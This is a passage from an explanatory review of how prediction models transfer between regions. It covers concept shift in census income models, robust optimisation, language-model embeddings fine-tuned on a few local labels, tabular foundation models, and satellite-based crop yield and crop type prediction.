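Accuracy in California hardly changed, at 81.8%, but in Puerto Rico it rose from 71.4% to 79.7%. The drop between the two shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1, and most of the reduction came from the concept-shift term. All 22 algorithms in the benchmark did better in Puerto Rico with the extra variable. The improvement required no new labels, because the extra variable had already been recorded in both places. This won't always be possible, since a new input has to be available for both the source and target records.

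Why the variable worked is less clear. Liu and colleagues suggest that proficiency serves as the unrecorded variable U in the first section. Another possibility is that poor English goes with low pay in California for reasons specific to California, and that a model that has learned this predicts fewer high incomes in Puerto Rico. Nearly 90% of Puerto Ricans in the data are below the threshold, so anything that lowers the predictions is likely to raise accuracy. Both explanations could be partly true. Even the improved model was almost ten points less accurate than answering "no" for everyone.

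In South Dakota, adding English proficiency made no significant difference, even though the California model lost 9.9 points there and Liu and colleagues attributed 65% of that loss to concept shift. A variable can correct for concept shift only if it affects the outcome and its values differ between the two regions among people with the same recorded inputs. Wage levels or the cost of living might be better candidates for South Dakota, but the study didn't test them.

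Success with one target after adding a variable is no evidence that the model will transfer to the next. An analyst who had tested only in Puerto Rico would have been badly overconfident. Anyone building one model for many regions has to search for missing variables again for each target, and the search depends on someone who knows the place.

### How common concept shift is

Each of the seven main tasks in WhyShift pairs one source with up to 50 targets. In 87.2% of the pairs where accuracy fell by more than eight points, concept shift accounted for more than half of the fall. The August 2025 revision, which has a new title, covers eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. It again found that concept shift was the most common kind of shift.

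These figures cover only the transfers that went badly. The California income model lost more than five points in 14 of its 50 targets, and concept shift was the main cause in 13 of those. In other subjects, differences in the inputs were sometimes the main cause. This was true for three of the four source states in predicting the severity of traffic accidents, and for a public health insurance model applied to a later period in the same state.

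Models also transferred less well between places than between demographic groups. In five common fairness datasets, Liu and colleagues trained on the largest group, such as white men, and tested on the smallest, such as non-white women. The resulting models performed nearly as well on the smallest group as the best models of their kind. For Puerto Rico, by contrast, the California model's relative regret was at least 1.7, since its error was 28.6% and the constant rule's was 10.6%.

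### A good score at home says little about the target

Researchers working with images have often found that models' accuracy on the target rises almost linearly with their accuracy on the source. If this held everywhere, one could choose a model by testing candidates only on source data. Liu and colleagues tested this by training 22 algorithms with 200 settings each and comparing their accuracies in the two regions. The last column of the table below gives the R² of the best-fitting straight line.

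| Source → target | Outcome | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to concept shift | R² of source and target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California → Puerto Rico | Income above $50,000 | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| California → South Dakota | Income above $50,000 | 9.9 | 65% | 0.50 |
| Mississippi → Hawaii | Same address a year ago | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| New York → Bogotá | Taxi ride over 30 minutes | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
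| Nebraska → Louisiana | Public health insurance | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| California → Oregon | Severe traffic accident | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| New York State, 2010 → 2017 | Public health insurance | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Younger → older Californians | Income above $50,000 | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The link is strong in the last two rows, where differences in the inputs dominate, and much weaker in the other six, where the shift is mostly concept shift. The researchers created the last row by changing the age mix. Among the six, a larger share of concept shift doesn't go with a weaker link, and the taxi pair has both the largest share and the highest R². Eight hand-picked pairs can support only a rough contrast between the two kinds of shift.

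By contrast, *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), which presents another benchmark for data in tables, reports a linear trend between source and target accuracy. It also finds that the gap between the two is closely related to changes in how common each outcome is. This agrees with the Puerto Rican case, where the share of high earners fell by three quarters. The benchmarks may disagree about the trend because they use different tasks and models, but the disagreement makes it unsafe to assume as a general rule that source accuracy does or does not predict target accuracy.

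A few labeled records from the target region can help choose between models, even when there are too few to train one. When Liu and colleagues selected each method's settings by accuracy on Puerto Rican records instead of Californian ones, tree methods and robust methods improved substantially. Selecting settings by performance on the worst-served subgroup in California made no significant difference.

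### Preparing for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation, or DRO, tries to prepare a model for a shift before anyone knows what it will be. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the source records. DRO minimises the largest average loss over a whole set 𝒫 of distributions near the source:

minimise over models f: max over Q in 𝒫 of E_Q[loss(f(X), Y)].

The set 𝒫 is called the ambiguity set, and the versions of DRO differ mainly in how they define it. CVaR-DRO allows any subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction α of the source, so with α = 0.1 it minimises the average loss on the worst-predicted tenth of the records. χ²-DRO allows any reweighting of the records within a chosen statistical distance.

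Unlike the importance weights in the first section, these weights can depend on the outcome as well as the inputs. They can give low-earning graduates more weight than high-earning ones, so in principle 𝒫 can include a population with Puerto Rico's outcomes. But 𝒫 also includes many populations that don't exist anywhere, and the model is trained for whichever population it performs worst on.

The results varied from one pair to the next. The table gives target accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten trained models.

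| Method | California → Puerto Rico | Mississippi → Hawaii | Nebraska → Louisiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 73.2 | 76.9 | 66.3 |
| XGBoost | 71.7 | 71.2 | 70.1 |
| Neural network | 68.9 | 76.4 | 66.4 |
| Neural network with χ²-DRO | 73.2 | 78.4 | 60.9 |
| Neural network with CVaR-DRO | 71.7 | 78.3 | 61.7 |

In Puerto Rico, DRO improved the neural network but only brought it level with logistic regression. DRO gave the best results in Hawaii and the worst in Louisiana. Its scores were also much less stable. One variant designed to tolerate outliers averaged 71.0% in Puerto Rico with a standard deviation of 10.2 points, compared with 0.6 for XGBoost. The 2025 revision concludes that robust methods do no better than ordinary ones. *Subgroup Robustness Grows on Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022) had already tested more than 340,000 model configurations and found that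 tree methods perform well across subgroups, even compared with methods built for robustness or fairness. In WhyShift, trees were competitive in most settings because they fitted the source better, but they lost about as much accuracy as other methods when applied to the target.

Namkoong later analyzed 10,000 DRO models in *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts* and found some of the reasons. The underlying model type, such as trees or a neural network, affected target accuracy more than the ambiguity set did. The worst-case populations that DRO constructed from Californian records didn't match real states. Training tree models on such a population for the health-insurance task improved accuracy in the worst of the 50 target states but greatly reduced overall accuracy across the states. Namkoong recommends building ambiguity sets from observed shifts, but in early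 trials performance depended heavily on which variables were allowed to shift.

### Choosing source states without any outcomes

The researchers in this case chose California as the source. Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Data quality or data quantity?*, use the same census data to try to identify the best source state before anyone has collected outcomes. They assume that regions differ through many small random changes, which make some combinations of inputs and outcome slightly more common and others slightly rarer. Under this assumption, they can predict the amount of concept shift from the amount of shift in the inputs.

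The "data usefulness coefficient" needs only averages of the input variables. For each variable, it subtracts the average in the sample already collected from the target's known average and from the candidate source's average. The squared correlation between these two sets of differences, across all variables, estimates the fraction of the avoidable error that the new source would remove. Its precision depends on the number of input variables, so more records alone won't make it reliable.

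They tested it by predicting the logarithm of income in California, first from 30 Californian records, which gave a mean squared error of 0.73, and then with 1,000 records added from one other state. The coefficient ranked New York and New Jersey above Pennsylvania and Ohio, and adding records from higher-ranked states tended to give lower errors. Weighting the two datasets by the paper's formula was never worse on average than merging them.

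The formula has the same form as the one for the food survey. With n target labels and m source labels, the effective sample size is

n + 1/(d² + 1/m),

where d² measures the strength of the random differences, so the source again adds a limited number of labels, at most 1/d². Zhang and Rothenhäusler also work out when to stop buying source data. Suppose that 1/d² is 200 and a source label costs a quarter as much as a target label. In the simple case where only the source is randomly perturbed, the analyst should stop at 200 source labels. Together they are worth 100 target labels and cost as much as 50.

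Puerto Rico shows how the assumption could fail. Non-white people make up 38% of the Californian records, 34% of the Puerto Rican ones and 10% of those from South Dakota, while the balance of men and women is similar in all three. Puerto Rico is therefore far more like California in race and sex than South Dakota is. But 27% of the South Dakotans earn more than $50,000, against 10.6% of the Puerto Ricans, and this makes South Dakota much closer to California in the outcome. The coefficient would use the other inputs too and might rank the two correctly. Still, when one strong cause such as a weaker economy separates two regions, there is no reason to expect the inputs to show how much the outcomes differ.

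*Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (Jin and Rothenhäusler, 2026) presents a related method for correcting an estimate of the target's average outcome when the target has inputs but no outcomes. The method divides the difference between regions into a systematic change in some inputs and a random remainder that affects inputs and outcomes together. It reweights the source records only for the systematic change, because weights that follow every random fluctuation become noisy. For the remainder, it averages predictions over both regions' inputs and widens the stated uncertainty. On three datasets, including census data with Oregon as the target, the method had smaller errors than methods that assume covariate shift alone, and its intervals contained the true value more often. It treats the remainder as having no preferred direction, so it can't correct an estimate for a place where incomes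 are consistently lower for the same inputs.

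## Census predictions across US states with 32 local labels

In 2024 Zeng and colleagues used the same census survey as the California and Puerto Rico example to test transfer between 51 states and territories. They predicted three yes-or-no outcomes: whether a working adult earns more than $50,000, whether someone aged 18 to 35 lives at the same address as a year earlier, and whether someone under 65 with an income below $30,000 has public health insurance. Each state or territory served as the source for the other 50, which gives 2,550 pairs per outcome and 7,650 in total. Some of the methods received a few dozen labelled records from the target.

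For every pair, they trained on 20,000 source records and tested on 20,000 target records. They compared 22 algorithms in 261,000 configurations in total. Concept shift was again the main reason for lost performance. The 7,650 pairs overlap heavily, since each state is the target in 50 of them per outcome, so they provide much less independent evidence than 7,650 unrelated pairs would.

Their proposal relies on language models, which have learned from huge amounts of text about jobs, schooling and places. If the inputs contain some of that knowledge, a prediction model might need only a few local labels to learn the rest.

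### From a census record to a prediction

A census record might describe a 42-year-old nurse in California who has a bachelor's degree and works 40 hours a week. A program writes the record out as text, with a short sentence for each entry ("The age is 42"), and skips missing entries. It adds the name of the state and one line describing the prediction task. The language model e5-Mistral-7B-Instruct then converts the text into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so the records of a nurse and a paramedic should end up close together, although the census file stores their jobs as separate codes.

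The embedding goes into a neural network that outputs the probability of each answer. The researchers train this network on the 20,000 Californian records and leave the language model unchanged. The network, which they call shallow, has about 4.5 million adjustable weights.

To adapt it to Puerto Rico, they continue training it on 32 labelled Puerto Rican records. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, is at most a tenth of its original value, and they make at most 100 passes through the records. These limits keep the adapted network close to the source model, much as the shrinkage penalty does in the food example.

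The fine-tuned models actually use 64 target labels, because the researchers need another 32 to choose settings such as the learning rate. This validation set contains equal numbers of both answers, which is easy to arrange with a large labelled file but not in the field. High earners are so rare in the Puerto Rican data that finding 16 of them would take about 150 random interviews.

The researchers score the models by macro F1. For one answer, F1 combines precision (the share of people given that answer for whom it is right) with recall (the share of people with that answer whom the model finds):

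F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for low earners and high earners. In Puerto Rico, predicting a low income for everyone is highly accurate, but its macro F1 is only 0.47 because it gets an F1 of 0.94 for low earners and 0 for high earners.

### How often the embeddings came first

No method wins everywhere, so the paper reports how often each one wins clearly. Its measure, FractionBest, is

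FractionBest is the number of pairs where the method leads the runner-up by more than one point, divided by the number of pairs where any method does.

The table compares networks that use embeddings with methods that use the ordinary census entries.

| Outcome | FractionBest, no fine-tuning | FractionBest, 32 labels for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 85% | 86% |
| Same address a year ago | 78% | 86% |
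| Public health insurance | 45% | 56% |

These percentages exclude every pair where the top two methods are within a point of each other, which probably overstates how often the embeddings win. Three of the competitors are closely related tree methods that often score about the same, so when one of them wins, another is likely to be within a point and the pair is excluded. If embeddings lead in 40 of 100 pairs, 30 of them by more than a point, and tree methods lead in the other 60, only five by more than a point, then FractionBest for the embeddings is 30/35, or 86%, even though they lost most of the pairs.

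Average scores avoid this problem. In the 500 pairs with the most concept shift, switching a neural network from census entries to embeddings raised its macro F1 by 2.4 points for income and 9.9 for address without any fine-tuning, which put it ahead of XGBoost on both. For insurance, the switch made the network worse, but fine-tuning on 32 labels then added 5.4 points and moved it from about three points behind XGBoost to 2.2 points ahead.

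Over all 2,550 insurance pairs, however, fine-tuning gained only 1.2 points on average. If the worst 500 gained 5.4, the other 2,050 gained about 0.2. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from a fifth of the pairs, and the researchers needed thousands of target labels to identify those pairs. A survey team with 64 labels can't tell whether its pair is one of them. Fine-tuning still looks like a sensible default, because it helped a lot where concept shift was strong and did little harm on average elsewhere.

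### What general knowledge can and can't do

Zeng and colleagues aim to find features for which the difference between source and target is simple enough to learn from 10 to 100 labels. This resembles estimating only an offset from the source model. Suppose that nurses, teachers and social workers all earn less in the target state than in the source. A model that treats their occupations as unrelated codes needs local labels for each. But if the occupations' embeddings are close together, a few labelled teachers will also lower the predictions for nurses. The same mechanism causes errors if only teachers earn less.

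Embeddings don't remove concept shift. Two people in the same state with identical census entries get identical embeddings, because the language model receives no other information about them. A variable missing from the census form, such as the strength of the local labour market in the invented income example, is also missing from the text. The text does name the state, and the language model may well associate Puerto Rico with lower incomes. But the network is trained only on Californian records, so it can't learn how a different state name should change its predictions.

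The paper also offers a theoretical argument based on the error bound from the first section. The remainder in that bound is the lowest combined error any single model can achieve across the two regions. The researchers conjecture that this remainder is smaller with embeddings than with census entries, because the language model's knowledge brings the two regions' rules closer together. They don't measure it, and they acknowledge that such bounds are too loose to give useful numbers for neural networks.

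General knowledge may also be wrong for an unusual place. *INCONVENIENT* (Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues, 2026) points out that most tests of language models on tables use small training sets and don't show whether the models' knowledge helps when the training data contradict it. Its benchmark deliberately creates such conflicts, using about 15,500 biased training samples drawn from 200 datasets. In each sample, some input's link to the outcome is stronger, weaker or reversed compared with the population used for testing. The general pattern is correct in these tests, and the training sample is misleading. In transfer between states, the target state may instead depart from the national pattern, with only 32 local labels available to detect the difference.

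### Adding written facts about each state

Zeng and colleagues also tried supplying some of the missing context. They converted the "Economy" section of each state's Wikipedia page into a second embedding and attached it to every record from that state. In another version, GPT-4 wrote a summary of how the state differs from others on the predicted outcome. When they applied the model to the target state, they used that state's text instead.

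The results were inconsistent. Without fine-tuning, both kinds of text improved income predictions and worsened address predictions. With fine-tuning, both improved insurance predictions but again worsened address predictions. For insurance, the Wikipedia text added 1.4 points on average over all pairs and 1.7 in the worst 500. The researchers conclude that the right information helps, but that finding it takes considerable work.

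The experiment's design may be part of the reason. Each network trained on one source state, so the state text was the same for all 20,000 training records, and the network could not learn how a weaker economy changes the link between schooling and income. Switching to another state's text therefore changes the predictions in a way that was not learned from the training data. Training on many states at once would let the network compare their descriptions, but would require labelled data from all of them.

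A third version used the 32 labelled target records themselves as the text. For income, this did about as well as fine-tuning the network on the same records. It did worse than fine-tuning for the other two outcomes, and for address it did worse than no adaptation.

### Dividing 64 labels between fitting and checking

The researchers compared two ways to use 64 local labels, again on the 500 worst pairs for each outcome. One used all 64 for validation, to choose between versions of the source model. The other used 32 for validation and 32 for fine-tuning. The even split did much better for address and insurance, but only marginally better for income.

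Additional validation labels probably add so little because accuracy measured on small samples is imprecise. If a model is right 75% of the time, its measured accuracy on 32 records has a standard error of 7.7 percentage points. With 64 records the standard error is 5.4 points, still too large to separate settings that differ by a point or two. Comparisons between settings are somewhat more precise because every setting is scored on the same records. Using 32 labels for fitting instead can at least correct a large error that many records share.

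The experiment doesn't show that splitting the labels evenly is best. A third plan would choose the settings in advance, perhaps by testing them on pairs of data-rich states, and use all 64 labels for fitting.

Neither plan gives the team a reliable estimate of how good its final model is. The winning setting's validation score is too optimistic because the team chose that setting for its high score. With 12 equally good settings, the number the researchers tried for fine-tuning, the winner would look about 12 points too accurate on 32 records if the errors were independent. Shared records make the exaggeration smaller but don't remove it. The researchers could test on 20,000 other target records, but a real team would have to set aside a third group of labels or cross-validate the whole procedure, including the choice of settings.

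Fine-tuning the network mattered more than the choice of fine-tuning method. Updating every weight gave similar results to LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that are added to them. Adjusting only the embedding of the state text did about as well, except on insurance, where it was several points worse.

### Which competitors received target labels

All the trained methods could use 32 target labels to choose their settings. The researchers fine-tuned neural networks on a further 32, using either embeddings or ordinary census entries as input. They also put 32 labelled target records into the prompt of GPT-4o mini, a general-purpose language model. Logistic regression, support vector machines, tree methods and the robust methods from the previous section were not trained on any target labels.

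The model that leads XGBoost by 2.2 points on insurance therefore used 64 target labels, while XGBoost used 32. XGBoost could have used the other 32, for example as extra training records with a large weight. The researchers also did not train tree methods on the embeddings, because trees are slow with thousands of inputs. The fairest test of the embeddings is against the fine-tuned network on census entries, which had the same labels and the same kind of model.

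The study also lacks a target-only model. GPT-4o mini comes closest, since its prompt contained target records and no source records, but its predictions also draw on a great deal of general knowledge from outside those records. The fine-tuned networks clearly beat it. A logistic regression fitted to the embeddings of the 64 target records would have been an easy baseline to add. Without a target-only baseline, the results show that fine-tuning improves a source model, but not that using the 20,000 source records improves on using the target records alone.

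### Networks that give everyone the same answer

Models trained on embeddings can also end up predicting the same answer for everyone, which accuracy does not reveal. In *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) repeated part of the income study in six states with four language models. They trained 4,615 configurations, pairing each network or tree method trained on census entries with an identically configured one trained on embeddings. Many configurations that worked on census entries failed in this way on embeddings.

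A collapsed model that always predicts a low income can look excellent in Puerto Rico, where it is far more accurate than in California. Collapsed models also all have the same pair of source and target accuracies. A line through that cluster and the remaining models can fit well, so source accuracy appears to predict target accuracy when it doesn't. Mattioli and colleagues add that a language model's rank on a popular embedding leaderboard was a poor guide to its usefulness here.

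The study uses examples chosen to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how common the problem is in practice. Selecting a model with 32 balanced labels should catch most cases, since a model that always gives the same answer has a macro F1 of only 0.33 on a balanced set. A team that selected by accuracy on random Puerto Rican records could easily pick such a model.

### Tabular foundation models

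Since 2025 the main alternative to embeddings has been the tabular foundation model, a network pretrained on a very large number of tables, most of them usually synthetic. Given labelled rows, called the context, it predicts outcomes for new rows without further training. The best-known family is TabPFN. Zeng and colleagues tested an early version with 1,024 source records as context, and their fine-tuned networks outperformed it. Newer versions are more accurate and can take far more rows.

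Tabular foundation models still have no clear advantage over tree methods when the state changes. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, tested income predictions across Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan, with models trained in one state and tested in another. They divided people into four groups by income class and a second characteristic, then averaged the groups' accuracies so that small groups count as much as large ones. The last column shows this average for the same three states when the training data came from the state being tested.

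| Model | Arizona → Massachusetts | Massachusetts → Michigan | Michigan → Arizona | Average | Average, trained in the same state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 77.96 | 79.67 | 76.82 | 78.15 | 79.13 |
| CatBoost (trees) | 77.66 | 79.60 | 76.68 | 77.98 | 78.86 |
| TabPFN-3 | 77.95 | 79.69 | 76.81 | 78.15 | 79.64 |
| TabICL | 78.03 | 79.73 | 76.98 | 78.25 | 79.62 |
| TabFM | 77.97 | 79.90 | 77.09 | 78.32 | 79.63 |

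Within a state, the foundation models beat XGBoost by about half a point. After a transfer, TabPFN-3 and XGBoost are level, and the best foundation model leads by less than 0.2 points. The later TabPFN-3.5 averaged 78.25 on the transfers.

XGBoost trained in Massachusetts scored two points higher in Michigan than XGBoost trained in Michigan. This is probably because of how the score is calculated. Massachusetts has more high earners, so a model trained there predicts high incomes more readily, which raises its score when high and low earners count equally as groups. The order might well reverse under ordinary accuracy.

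The same measure helps explain an apparent exception to the poor record of robust optimisation. Kim and colleagues used robust optimisation to adjust 8,320 parameters of TabPFN-3, about 0.016% of the total, with source data only. One version raised the transfer average from 78.15 to 79.15 and the accuracy of the worst group from 64.2% to 71.9%, though it did worse than the unadjusted model when transferring from Massachusetts to Michigan. Robust training aims to improve results for small groups, and this measure gives those improvements extra weight.

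Other comparisons also found modest losses between states. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) predicted whether Americans voted, using context from outside the South and testing in the South. Most models had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.90 outside the South and lost little in the South. Losses were larger in a different task, predicting lead in children's blood, when the context came from richer households and the test cases from poorer ones. Since AUROC measures only ranking, turnout estimates for the South could still be badly wrong.

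*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) reports that TabPFN v2.5 predicted income with 79.9% accuracy in one state and 76.8% in another. The paper's main contribution is an alarm that needs no labels from the new place. The method briefly retrains the model to contradict its own predictions on the new records while staying correct on labelled source records. If the model can easily do both, that is treated as a warning sign. For this pair of states, where the drop in accuracy was too small to count as harmful, the alarm correctly stayed silent 98% of the time with TabPFN but only 42% with TabICL. The researchers exclude concept shift from the alarm's scope because no method can detect it without target labels.

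None of these three studies gave the foundation models any target labels. The obvious way to add them, putting the target records in the context and filling the remaining space with source records, can make predictions worse. In simulations for *Context-Constrained Transfer Learning for Tabular Foundation Models via Data Distillation* (2026), half of the source records followed a rule close to the target's and the other half followed a less similar one. Adding randomly chosen source records gave much larger errors than using the target records alone, and raising the context limit from 500 to 1,000 rows barely helped.

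## Maize yields: from four African countries to a fifth

The census models predicted yes-or-no outcomes. When the outcome is a quantity, such as the weight of maize harvested per hectare, a model can also fail because typical values are higher or lower in the target region. In *Do Foundation Model Embeddings Improve Cross-Country Crop Yield Generalisation?*, Adjei (2026) studied 6,404 maize yields from Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, Rwanda and Tanzania, recorded between 2017 and 2022. Adjei used each country in turn as the target and the other four together as the source. Most of the yields come from GROW-Africa, a database of 535,844 crop-yield observations that Geyman, Ferris and colleagues (2025) published.

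Measuring yields requires ground surveys, but satellites photograph every country. A model that could estimate yields from these images would be most useful where surveys are rare.

Adjei described the land around each field in three ways. The first used brightness in ten bands of light measured by Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, indices of greenness and moisture, and rainfall statistics. The second was an embedding from Prithvi-EO, a foundation model that IBM and NASA pretrained to fill in hidden parts of satellite images. The third was an embedding from a vision model pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs. Adjei fitted ridge regression, a random forest and XGBoost to each description.

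| Inputs | R², random cross-validation | R², whole country held out |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite bands and rainfall | 0.19 to 0.29 | −0.09 to −0.07 |
| Prithvi-EO embeddings | 0.18 to 0.30 | −0.07 to −0.03 |
| ImageNet embeddings | 0.17 to 0.22 | −0.04 |

The scores of all nine combinations fell by 0.21 to 0.36 when a whole country was held out. In that test, the three kinds of input differed by less than 0.07, while a single model's scores varied far more between target countries, so the inputs can't be ranked from this experiment.

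The negative scores look mild because Adjei pooled the predictions for all five countries and compared them with the overall average yield. When Adjei scored each country separately and averaged the results, R² was between −0.47 and −0.63.

### Recognising the country

The folds in the random split mix all five countries, although Adjei calls it a within-country test. Based on the averages in the paper, predicting each country's average yield for every field there would score about 0.27, and the best model scored 0.30. This comparison slightly understates the models' performance, because Adjei trained them on the logarithm of yield, and converting back tends to give predictions that are too low. Even so, a model could get most of its score just by identifying which country a field is in.

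Satellite data can reveal location, which makes this shortcut possible. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverable Geographic Location Information in Earth-Observation Embeddings*, tried to predict the coordinates of 284 European solar farms from embeddings of their images. One set of embeddings came from AlphaEarth, a Google DeepMind model that summarises a year of observations of each 10-metre square of land in 64 numbers. With these, the average error was 180 km, compared with 392 km using a single Sentinel-2 pixel and about 1,350 km for random guesses. Four-fifths of the farms were in Spain, and the test didn't include Prithvi-EO, so it shows only that such shortcuts are available.

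Goyal, Sar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AlphaEarth Embeddings for Crop Mapping*, classified maize, rice and wheat fields in five US counties and tested the county name as a shortcut. Without imagery, the name gave a macro F1 of 0.71 in random folds, because nearly all the rice was in one county and nearly all the wheat in another.

*Scalable Country-Level Crop Yield Modeling for Food Security and Risk Mitigation* (Hobbs, Anttila-Hughes and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure for African yields, with a model that explained over 50% of the spatial variation in average yields across several countries. Hobbs and colleagues held out whole clusters of farms, but in countries that also supplied training data. Averages are also less noisy than the yields of single fields.

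### What a wrong average does to R²

Adjei doesn't give the following calculation, but it needs only the paper's country averages. Let e be the actual yield minus the predicted yield, ē the average of e in the target country, and σ the standard deviation of yields there. Then

R² = 1 − Var(e)/σ² − (ē/σ)².

The middle term is the share of the variation between fields that the model doesn't explain, and the last term is the penalty for getting the country's average wrong.

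Take the simplest source model, which predicts the average yield of the other four countries for every field. It explains no differences between fields, so Var(e) equals σ² and R² is just −(ē/σ)². The other four countries average 3,034 kg per hectare, while Nigeria averages 1,256 with a standard deviation of 1,222. The model is therefore 1,778 kg too high on average, and

R² = −(1,778/1,222)² = −2.12,

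which matches the score that Adjei reports for this model.

The last column of the table gives the break-even number of randomly chosen local fields. The calculation is the same as in the food example, except that δ is now the gap between the two averages.

| Held-out country | Average yield (kg/ha) | Average of the other four | R² of predicting that average | Break-even number of local fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
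| Tanzania | 3,255 | 2,638 | −0.14 | 7.3 |
| Kenya | 3,278 | 2,627 | −0.17 | 6.0 |
| Rwanda | 3,993 | 2,505 | −0.63 | 1.6 |
| Malawi | 1,918 | 3,041 | −0.68 | 1.5 |
| Nigeria | 1,256 | 3,034 | −2.12 | 0.5 |

In Nigeria, the yield of one randomly chosen field is on average a better estimate of the country's average yield than the mean of the 5,449 observations from the other four countries. The source data are most useful in Tanzania, but even there their mean is only about as accurate as the mean of seven local fields.

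The trained models did somewhat better than this simplest model, with R² values of −0.03 to −0.09 against about −0.14 when scored on all five countries together. But a target-only average is a more demanding baseline. Predicting the mean yield of n random local fields gives an expected R² of −1/n in any country. With three fields that is −0.33, which is better than the best trained model's average of −0.47 across the five countries.

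### Correcting the offset

A few local yields can correct the level of the predictions. The analyst runs the source model on n local fields, averages its errors and adds that average to every later prediction. This is the simplest case of estimating only an offset from the target labels. On average, it replaces the last term of the formula with Var(e)/(nσ²), the error added by estimating the offset from a sample.

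With 20 random Nigerian fields, the average yield has a standard error of 1,222/√20, or about 273 kg. If the source model predicts the same yield everywhere, the correction raises R² from −2.12 to about −0.05. This removes nearly all the harm from the transfer, but the corrected model still doesn't predict which fields yield more than others.

For that, the source model has to explain some of the differences between Nigerian fields. If it explained 10% of them and had the same 1,778 kg offset, its R² would be −2.02 before the correction and about 0.06 after it. The uncorrected score would make this model look almost as useless as a constant, even though some of what it learned carries over to Nigeria. Adjei's results don't show whether this was true of any of the models, because the paper reports no scores with the country averages removed.

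The inputs may also have been too coarse for that. Adjei took the satellite bands from a circle of 500 metres radius around each field, an area of about 79 hectares. In the part of Senegal mapped in *Embedding-based Crop Type Classification in the Groundnut Basin of Senegal* (Lisaius, Keshav and colleagues, 2026), more than nine in ten fields were smaller than two hectares. If the Kenyan or Malawian fields are of similar size, neighbouring farms with very different yields would have almost identical inputs.

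The 20 fields have to be a random sample of the country. Twenty fields in two villages are a much poorer guide to the national average, and an offset measured in a drought year will be wrong in a wet one. Official statistics may be a cheaper source for the average yield, and Adjei suggests adjusting for each country's usual yield.

The Nigerian figures need particular caution because GROW-Africa has almost no precisely located fields in Nigeria. Adjei instead used production statistics for administrative areas and treated the centre of each area as a field. Area averages usually vary less than single fields. If Nigerian fields varied as much as Tanzanian ones, the standard error from 20 of them would be 373 kg instead of 273 kg, but the break-even number would still be below one. Poor Nigerian labels also can't explain the overall failure, since R² with satellite bands and rainfall was still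 between −0.28 and −0.14 when Adjei excluded Nigeria.

### What the yield study leaves open

Adjei concludes that the main obstacle is label shift, because the hardest countries were those whose yields differ most from the rest. But predicting the wrong average yield for a country lowers R² whatever the cause. Label shift in the strict sense would mean that fields with the same yield look the same from space in every country. Equally green fields may also yield less in Nigeria because of differences in seed, fertiliser or soil, none of which the inputs record, and that would be concept shift. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to check whether fields with similar yields look alike in different countries.

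The experiment can't support Adjei's further claim that no description of the images, however rich, could recover yields in a country whose yields lie in a very different range. Adjei left Prithvi-EO's weights unchanged and gave it one combined image per season, although its designers built it for series of images. A single image doesn't show when the crop turned green or ripened. IBM and NASA also pretrained the model mostly on North American landscapes, where fields are much larger. The study didn't test fine-tuning or any other use of local labels. Adjei lists all of these as limitations.

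### Why crop types often transfer better

Identifying which crop is growing is easier for a model than predicting its yield. Rice follows a similar course of growth in every country, but its yield also depends on what the farmer could afford to put into the soil.

Tong and Wang (2025), in *Invariant Features for Global Crop Type Classification*, tested this with about 300,000 samples from eight countries on five continents. Their model, CropNet, takes a grid with ten Sentinel-2 bands on one axis and successive five-day periods on the other. Its filters cover three bands and three periods at a time, so it can learn combinations such as one band rising while its neighbour falls. They shifted the calendar by up to 30 days during training, stretched or compressed the season, and varied the brightness. For countries south of the equator, they moved the input period by six months.

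The table gives accuracy in per cent without any target labels. The older method summarises each field's year by fitting smooth seasonal curves.

| Source → target | Seasonal curves | AlphaEarth | CropNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| France → Belgium | 80.9 | 97.0 | 98.2 |
| France → Netherlands | 78.4 | 92.7 | 96.2 |
| France → United Kingdom | 62.1 | 93.7 | 95.8 |
| United States → France | 52.2 | 61.7 | 87.8 |
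| France → China | 74.6 | 39.6 | 82.5 |
| France → United States | 53.2 | 79.5 | 80.4 |
| United States → Australia | 64.5 | 46.3 | 88.5 |
| United States → Argentina | 54.5 | 29.3 | 74.8 |
| France → Argentina | 45.7 | 28.1 | 77.0 |

CropNet kept most of its advantage over the seasonal curves when trained without the altered data, beating them by 5 to 35 points on every transfer. Tong and Wang attribute this to the detailed time series and to filters that combine bands and periods. The alterations added 0.3 to 7 points, with the largest gains in transfers from France to distant regions. From France to the United States, shifting the calendar alone raised accuracy from 73.3% to 79.4%.

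AlphaEarth did well between neighbouring countries but often failed over long distances. In Australia, answering "other crop" every time would have scored 47%, slightly more than AlphaEarth did. AlphaEarth is somewhat disadvantaged in the southern-hemisphere comparisons because its embeddings summarise a calendar year, which combines the end of one growing season with the start of the next, but this doesn't explain its failure in China.

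These results come mostly from rich countries with large fields of a single crop. Tong and Wang expect transfer to be harder in sub-Saharan Africa, where farmers often grow several crops together and thinner crops leave more bare soil visible. They didn't train any models on labels from the target regions, so the table doesn't show how many local labels a model would need to match CropNet.

### When the choice of measure decides the winner

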